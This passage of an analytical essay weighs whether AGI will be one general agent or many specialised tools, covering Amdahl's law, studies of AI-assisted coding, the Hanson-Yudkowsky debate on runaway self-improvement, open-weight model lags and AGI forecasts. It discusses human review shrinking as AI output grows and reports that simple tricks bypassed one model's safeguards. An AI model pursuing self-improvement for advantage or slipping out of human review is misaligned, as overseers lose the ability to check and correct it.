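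People had already objected that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who released a powerful machine for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution and was unlikely to use the institute's safety theories either. The remedy, he said, would be security measures to stop them. That is a fair reply about a reckless programmer, but it doesn't address thousands of ordinary firms that each save a little money by checking less.

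Gwern, an independent writer, replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that those firms' customers want to reach their destination rather than get excellent directions. A person who has to approve every step also slows the system down. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, the firm could never more than double its speed, however fast its programs became, and it would lose business to a rival without that person.

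People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with help from chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and helped a good deal by choosing among them. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

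The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose an AI system gets 4 in every 100 invoices wrong, and a clerk who checks them catches half of the mistakes but wrongly changes 1 in 100 of the correct invoices. About 3 are wrong after the check, so the clerk helps. If the system improves until it gets only 1 in 100 wrong, the same clerk leaves about 1.5 wrong, and the firm would have fewer errors without the check.

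Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, when to run an experiment and how long to think. The evidence since then is mixed. Language models got much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, without acting. But OpenAI's o3 learned to check its programming answers by writing a second program when it was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and developers reward success. The economic argument doesn't depend on this one, because firms would have a reason to remove the person even if tools and agents were equally intelligent.

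### Amdahl's law

Gwern's trading example is an application of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In 1967 he pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If p is the share of a job that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and specialised tools can do nine of those hours' work instantly. The person still has an hour of work left, so the job goes ten times as fast, and improving the tools can't speed it up any further. If a general system then takes over the remaining work and does it in half an hour, the job goes twenty times as fast. The system may be worse than every tool at that tool's task, but because it can still use the tools, it only has to do better than the person who was directing them.

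The table shows what happens before the tools become instant. In every row they do 90% of the job.

| Speed of the tools | Overall speed-up | If the tools become twice as fast | If the other 10% goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a person's | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Instant | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Better tools are the best investment until the tools reach nine times a person's speed. Beyond that, the person's part of the work takes longer than the tools' part, so the success of specialised tools makes a general system more valuable. Even if Szabo is right that a specialist beats a general system at every particular task, the general system could still be the most valuable program to own.

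Drexler reasonably replies that whatever the person still does is also a task, and someone can build a service for it. The arithmetic doesn't require that service to be general. Whether another specialised tool is enough depends on what the person's last hour of work consists of. If it is all one activity, such as checking totals, another tool will do. But tools tend to take over regular work first and leave people with the unusual cases. Suppose the remaining 10% consists of a hundred different kinds of problem, each 0.1% of the job. A perfect tool for one of them raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to only about 10.1, which will rarely repay the cost of building it. A system that handles all hundred just twice as fast as a person doubles the maximum. An automated service that could produce a hundred such tools at almost no cost would also work, but it would have to be very general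 itself.

By the same logic, a general system has to handle every part of a job before people can drop out of the loop. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the milestones in the *AI 2027* forecast, says that a "superhuman coder" has to beat human engineers at every part of the work, including whichever part would otherwise hold up the rest. If a system does most of a director's job very well but a tenth of it very badly, a person still has to do that tenth.

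Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same, but cheap tools change which jobs people take on. A lawyer who once had time to read two hundred documents for a case may now have software search two million. Nobody would have attempted that before, so comparing it with the old job understates what the tools are worth. The limit also applies to each person's time, not to a whole company, which can hire more people to direct more tools if it can find and pay them.

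### What happened when programming sped up

Software is the best place to test the argument, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

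A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then bundles commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and add to the shared code. Eventually the team publishes a release for users. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools.

| Stage | Output compared with similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
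| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. By Amdahl's formula, making one part of a job 2.8 times as fast makes the whole job 1.3 times as fast if that part took about 36% of the original time. This is only a rough guide, since releases vary in size and many of the extra lines of code may be padding.

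Demirer and colleagues used a more flexible formula. When the output of one stage is multiplied by A, the output of the next is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{where } \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives from the one before, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.9 and the supply of code is unlimited, the next stage can gain at most tenfold under Amdahl's law and 2.2-fold under their estimate. One reason for the difference is that under Amdahl's law people can use the time they save for the remaining work, whereas this formula holds their effort at the later stage fixed.

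*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their pull requests within a year, using as much AI as they wanted. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that using AI accounts for a 1.46-fold rise, but the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose how much to use it. The pull requests also got bigger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

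Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level across the company while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

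This is much what Gwern predicted. People's share of the checking shrank because there was too much to check, and nobody needed to decide that they should leave the loop. The proportion of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but faults in code can take years to appear. He and colleagues also warn that counting pull requests doesn't measure what the code achieves.

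The company's experience also supports Drexler on one point. A service that only reviews code took over from the reviewers, rather than a general system in charge of the whole department. The two studies are also compatible. Both found that pull requests at least doubled, but only Demirer and colleagues followed the code as far as releases, where they found that most of the gain had disappeared.

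### Delays that a general system could not remove

A system that could do most cognitive tasks should be able to remove many of the delays between a pull request and a release. It could review the code, decide which changes belong together, test the result, write the instructions and answer users' complaints. It might also help with old software, where He and colleagues found little benefit from AI. Developers produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

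Customers are harder to speed up. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The apps may have been poor, in which case a better system could improve them. But people may also be slow to discover new apps and have limited time to use them.

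Some waiting is set by physical processes and can't be shortened. If doctors need to know whether a drug still works after a year, the trial takes a year. A general system might choose better drugs and so need fewer trials, but each of these trials would still take a year. If such waiting takes up 5% of a project's time, Amdahl's law limits the project's speed-up to twenty times, however fast the rest becomes.

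Other delays last only as long as people want them to. Where the law requires an engineer to sign the plans for a bridge, software can prepare everything except the signature, and only a change in the law can remove that step. A couple who want a new kitchen also have to agree on what they like, and most would not want a machine to decide for them.

People may therefore stay involved long after they stop directing the work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a group of agents a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives itself and gave people only narrow jobs, such as those that require physical presence. For example, an agent planning a house extension might pay a surveyor to photograph the drains, using the surveyor much as the surveyor now uses a specialised tool.

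## What competition implies for the owner of a single AGI

A company that owned an agent like that would not necessarily be powerful. If cheap specialised tools already did most valuable work, as Szabo expected, customers would pay only for what the agent did better. But one general model might cost so much less than hundreds of separate tools that one or two suppliers ended up with the whole market. And if the system could improve itself, its owner might turn a lead of a few weeks into one that no competitor could close.

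### Hanson and Yudkowsky on UberTool

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a small team with an AI could overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people make better versions of other tools, and occasionally a group of tools can improve one another. UberTool has found such a group and plans to spend millions on it, keeping the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had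 substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for working with computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

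If progress comes from many small insights, the first owner of an AGI would enter a market with many competitors. Together, they would have far more of those insights than the newcomer and would keep producing them.

Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. Engelbart's mouse, for example, did not make his brain any faster. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later argued that people never used the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to get more computing power and better algorithms for itself.

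The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a market pulls ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added several of his own. These are some of Hanson's:

| Condition | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Competitors have very different resources | Larger |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Larger |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger |
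| Competitors can find out what the others are doing | Smaller |
| Firms need supplies from one another | Smaller |
| Firms own large shares in one another | Losing matters less |

Hanson thought information leaks were especially important. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information becoming harder to contain.

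### Many and shared, or few and kept

Hanson expects many small improvements, which spread among firms that learn from each other. But Yudkowsky thinks a single project could find enough large improvements, and keep them to itself, to get far ahead of everyone else.

But the number of insights an advance requires doesn't determine whether they stay secret. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one large idea, and Google's researchers published it in 2017. A firm with an AI that could do research might run a million copies of it, and the copies could find thousands of small insights in secret. The firm would then have inside it the community that Engelbart lacked. This weakens Hanson's argument considerably, because he showed that tools need many insights, but not that one firm could never supply them. The firm would still lack the experience of outside users, who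 find faults that developers never think to look for.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might compete. Copying rivals' discoveries helps. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories made reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. A laboratory can also train its model on text produced by a rival's model, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The evidence on how much computing power distillation saves is patchy, but Epoch AI guesses that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it.

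A company that sells access to a general model also lets competitors copy some of the model's ability through distillation. UberTool avoided this problem by selling very little until it was ready to take over. A real laboratory would struggle to do the same, since it needs customers or investors to pay for its computers.

Knowledge also flows towards the leaders. They read everyone else's papers, hire other laboratories' researchers and spend most of their computing power on experiments, many of which a smaller rival could not afford. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power. So the record supports Hanson's claim that knowledge leaks, but less strongly supports the idea that the leaks make competitors equal.

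### How quickly a lead could grow

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which physicists started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For an AI, it would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. The total after many rounds is

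$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

If k is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 times the original improvement. If k is 1.1, every round after the fiftieth adds more than a hundred times the original improvement.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. If k is well below one, perhaps because each step up in ability takes exponentially more computing, self-improvement soon slows to a stop. If k is slightly above one, AI develops much as the world economy does, with many systems each contributing a little. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. Growth could still be very fast, and Hanson has predicted that the economy might double in a month to a year. If k is far above one, the first system that can keep improving itself gets far ahead of everyone else.

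The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the Chicago reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that can improve only when someone builds a new chip factory has rounds that last for years, while one that rewrites its own software might finish a round in hours.

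The value of a lead therefore depends on the speed of growth. Suppose the amount of useful work that the leading laboratory's systems can do doubles every D months, and a rival follows the same path L months later. At any time, the leader can do

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as much as the rival. For a lead of three months, that gives:

| Time to double | Leader's output compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
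| One year | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

A three-month lead is an ordinary business advantage with yearly doubling, but could be decisive with weekly doubling. If the leader's extra output also makes it grow faster than the rival, as Yudkowsky expects, it would be ahead by an even larger multiple. But weekly doubling would require almost every part of research to speed up at once. Programmers have so far made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, which shows how much a few slow steps can hold back the rest.

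### A cost model with invented numbers

Even an AGI that never improved itself could make its owner powerful if nobody else could match its price. The numbers in this example are invented. A general model costs $10 billion to build and can do every task that customers want. A specialised tool costs $50 million to build and does one task just as well. Both cost the same to run. For n tasks, the general model is cheaper if

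$$n \times \$50\text{ million} > \$10\text{ billion}$$

which is true for more than 200 tasks.

With 50 tasks, the tools cost $2.5 billion altogether and nobody should build the general model. With 1,000 tasks, they cost $50 billion. The owner of the only general model could charge customers almost that much and make a profit of nearly $40 billion. The owner could also undercut anyone who brought out a new tool, because using the model for one more task adds no development cost.

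Suppose that fine-tuning a general model into a specialist costs $1 million. If every developer first had to build the general model, the break-even point would move only from 200 tasks to about 204. But if an equally good general model is free to download, a competitor pays only for the fine-tuning.

| Tasks | Tools built from scratch | One general model | Tools fine-tuned from a free model |
|---|---|---|---|
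| 50 | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 200 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 1,000 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 10,000 | $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The last column also shows roughly the most that the owner of the $10 billion model could charge, since its customers could switch to fine-tuned tools. With 1,000 tasks, the owner would take in $1 billion and lose $9 billion. Owning a general model would be a bad investment even though every tool on the market would come from one.

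But the free model may arrive late, and the owner can charge full price until it does. If customers would pay $50 billion a year while nothing equalled the model, the owner would earn back its $10 billion in 73 days. It would lose money if its lead lasted two months, and make a profit of about $2.5 billion if it lasted three. The free model may also never arrive, because somebody has to pay for it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Epoch AI thought the company was backing away from them.

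The example leaves out jobs that no tool can do. Tools don't compete for those jobs, so the owner could charge up to what it would cost to hire a person. If tools already do the routine tasks, most of the owner's income from the AGI may come from these jobs.

### One large firm or several

Wei Dai, who had disagreed with Szabo about specialised programs, gave another reason in 2019 to expect AGI to favour large firms. Firms save money as they grow, but past a certain size the cost of managing employees who have their own aims outweighs further savings. A company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to the same person would have almost none of these costs. On efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

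*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further, concluding that a company should put as much of its computing power as it can into one enormous model. It argues that people trade because they can't merge their minds or copy one another's skills, and that an AI could do both. It also points out that the same few models are best at nearly everything.

Readers of the essay raised good objections. If copies of an AI learn on the job by changing their own parameters, they may diverge so much that one can no longer use what another has learned. Each copy would also need the private documents and instructions for its own job, so the copies would become specialists. And a skill might be like code from another project, which is easy to copy but hard to make work with everything else. Protein-structure prediction is also a significant exception to the rule that general models do best,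 in addition to Go, which the essay treats as a minor one.

Even if all those objections fail, the argument shows that an AGI company could be enormous, not that there would be only one. Two rivals could each have a perfectly coordinated workforce of copies and still compete fiercely on price. If general ability came from many agents with different owners, no single firm would own it.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition in the market for general-purpose models, but also reasons to expect fewer firms later. Training a model costs a great deal, serving another customer costs little, and the same model can be used in many industries. They were concerned that the market could tip towards one supplier, and that firms active at several stages, such as cloud computing and models, could use their strength at one stage to gain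 an advantage at another.

### How close the competitors are in 2026

So far, no single company has taken over the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the top of most tests, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counts four substantial companies selling access to closed models. Many more companies release open-weight models, which are the closest real equivalent to the free model in the example.

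*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on the same index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Major open-weight models since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind at release, and Raschka's figures show no clear trend.

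The consultancy SemiAnalysis describes a similar cycle over a longer period. Llama 2 scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of four tests, but by December 2024 the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what researchers test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements, including Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also made comparisons using GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the lags below are based on those models' release dates.

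| Measured by | Ability | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

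Epoch AI's figures suggest that hacking ability spreads more slowly than ability in general, but CAISI's suggest the opposite. It seems safer to conclude that open-weight models are usually three to seven months behind than to read much into the differences between subjects.

The true lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, and the makers of open-weight models may do so more.

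Prices have moved as they would in a competitive market. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader in September and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but the prices come from the companies' own price lists.

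Yet customers still pay more for the best models. Lambert, who is one of them, says closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones. Mozilla estimates that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours, and that open-weight models reach tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones. This resembles the invented example, in which free models hold down the price of familiar work and the leader earns money from work they can't yet do. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive work, which would encourage investment in efficient models for particular fields.

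Reliable figures on market share are harder to find. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. But Epoch AI warns that this is misleading, because most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these lags compare models that people can buy or download, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real distance between two laboratories is

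$$\text{real lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the public lag is three months, the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the real lag is six months. A follower that waits longer than the leader is closer than it looks.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on them by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and anyone could download it. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

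Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Zhipu, but the events they describe are still instructive. For about five months, Anthropic could decide who had a powerful new ability. This gave it real power without a monopoly or a machine that improved itself. That power ended when another company caught up, so its lasting effect depended on how many of the weaknesses the defenders had repaired by then.

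OpenAI also has models stronger than those it sells, including the one that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Sam Altman expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The first system its owner considers AGI could therefore exist for months before anyone outside the company could test it.

A laboratory that keeps a model private loses sales, but competitors can't distil the model without access to it. The laboratory can also use the model in its own research. In April, Epoch AI thought this use was perhaps making a noticeable but not decisive difference to the leading companies, and expected that to change within a few years. If so, leaders could pull ahead even if their advantage in computing power didn't grow.

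That is close to UberTool's plan, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Raschka's figures show a steady public lag, but this is weak evidence about the private one. If private models were speeding up the leaders' research, we would eventually expect their public models to draw further ahead, unless the leaders released only enough to stay slightly in front.

### The contract that depended on AGI

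OpenAI and Microsoft once had to settle who would own an AGI before one existed. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to shift its focus to building products, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI described an AGI as one system that could master more fields than any person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

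OpenAI later explained, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that the six members of its non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the result. It described AGI as "a highly autonomous system", whereas its charter uses the plural "systems". The difference could have mattered in court, because a collection of specialised products could satisfy the charter's wording but not the later one.

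The companies then reportedly adopted the $100 billion test that Hanna and Bender criticise. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an undisclosed 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors. That test is easier to apply than the charter's, but it measures commercial success, so a company could pass it with one very profitable narrow product or fail it with an excellent general system in a crowded market.

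In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI announced new terms that took effect on set dates instead of being triggered by a declaration of AGI.

| Microsoft's rights | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
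|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Use of models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

We can infer little about what Microsoft and OpenAI believed from their agreeing to a licence that ran to 2032 regardless of AGI. The agreement would be odd if both had been sure that AGI would arrive at a definite moment and give its owner control of the economy. But OpenAI gave flexibility and certainty as its reasons, and a contract that depends on an undefined word is a bad one whatever the parties expect. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 agreement, and Hanson's list implies that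 a firm with a large share in a competitor has less to fear from that competitor's success.

According to Huxiu, within about ten days around the launch of Astra, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there, and Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Six months earlier, before the new terms, a panel of experts might have had to decide which of them was right, with Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depending on the answer.

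## How the answer changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to decide what the term means. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, what would count as AGI, and whether the abilities it needs will arrive together or one at a time.

### The date of the last task

Suppose AGI means a machine that can do all 100 tasks on a list, and that engineers work on each task separately. Each takes ten years on average, and the chance of success in any year stays the same however long people have been trying (statisticians say that such waiting times have an exponential distribution). The first success comes after about five weeks on average, because it could be on any of the 100 tasks. When only one task is left, the average wait is ten years. The average number of years until machines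 can do m of the tasks is

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{99} + \dots + \frac{1}{101-m}\right)$$

This comes to about 7 years for half of the tasks, 23 years for ninety of them and 52 years for the whole list.

Now suppose that every task depends on one underlying ability, which takes eight years on average to develop, and that each task then needs about two more years of separate work. A single task still takes ten years on average, but the dates when machines can do each task are much closer together. If no task needs further work once the underlying ability exists, machines become able to do all of them at once.

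| How the tasks are related | Half of them | Ninety | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 7 years | 23 years | 52 years |
| Mostly dependent on one ability | 9 years | 13 years | 18 years |
| Wholly dependent on one ability | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

A forecaster who finds that machines can already do half the tasks on the list should expect AGI in another 45 years if the tasks are separate, but in about nine if they mostly depend on one ability. The wording of the definition also matters far more if the tasks are separate, because machines would then meet a definition that requires half the tasks decades before one that requires all of them. So people who think AGI is a name for many tools have more reason to define it precisely than people who think it is one real ability.

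A single difficult task can also delay AGI. If one of the hundred tasks takes a century on average to automate, AGI will take at least a century on average, even if machines can do the other 99 within a year.

The strong correlations between language models' scores suggest that the dates will fall close together, at least for the kinds of task these models attempt. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in paid work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. The researchers found little sign of "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master one narrow group of tasks and then another. Success rates rose steadily across the range of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, they rose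 from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

If the trend continues, the researchers expect models to succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030, with work that is just good enough. But they chose only tasks that a language model could attempt. On a full list of tasks, the last one AI learns to do is more likely to be one they left out, such as rewiring a house.

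### Hanson's estimate of a century or more

Robin Hanson, who thinks intelligence consists of many small tools, made a forecast that nearly treats the tasks as separate. In 2012 he asked researchers with about twenty years' experience how far their own part of AI had come towards human ability in that time. They typically said 5% to 10%, with little acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

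When AI Impacts asked him in 2019 whether this was still roughly his view, he discussed the chance that AGI would arrive unexpectedly early. If a single discovery could produce AGI, an average wait of two centuries would mean a chance of about half a percent every year, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. But if AGI needs a great many small advances, the early and late ones should roughly cancel out. The true date might then be 10% earlier or later than the estimate, and a surprise in the next few years would be almost impossible. This reasoning is sound if the advances are independent, but it fails if they have a common cause, because then they can all come early.

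Only the arrival of AGI before 2112 could show that Hanson's forecast of a century was too long, but the rates of progress he extrapolated have not lasted. Translation, programming and mathematics were separate subfields with their own methods, and AI improved quickly at all three once developers began training large language models. Hanson also said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost there. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training models on human feedback, now expects very rapid progress very soon, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

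His criticism of other people's forecasts has held up better. He distrusted surveys of AI researchers because the researchers expected computers to be able to do nearly everything long before people lost their jobs. "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" he asked.

### One survey and two dates

The largest survey of AI researchers had this problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

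| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, meant "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. Each researcher got one of the two questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The 2016 survey also found a large gap. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers expected machines to be able to do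 every task in about 45 years, but put an even chance of full automation 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have ignored the wording and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, or may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. The question about occupations also came last, after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

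The last of these differences fits the calculation about 100 tasks. Someone who reads "every task" may think of an ordinary task and give a date for that, while someone who has just thought of the hardest job will give a date for the last task. Hanson offers a similar explanation from psychology, that people tend to overlook messy details when they think about something in the abstract.

But the researchers were not good at picking the last job. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Since then, AI has made some of its fastest progress in programming and mathematics.

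Grace and colleagues also found that the forecasts depended on how they asked for a date. They asked half the researchers for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. The published 2047 combines the two. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, and proposes that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range represents the answers better than a single year does.

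### How the forecasters have done

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the typical researcher didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. A year earlier, the estimate had been about 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

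Other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people forecast, but it had reached 94% by September. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

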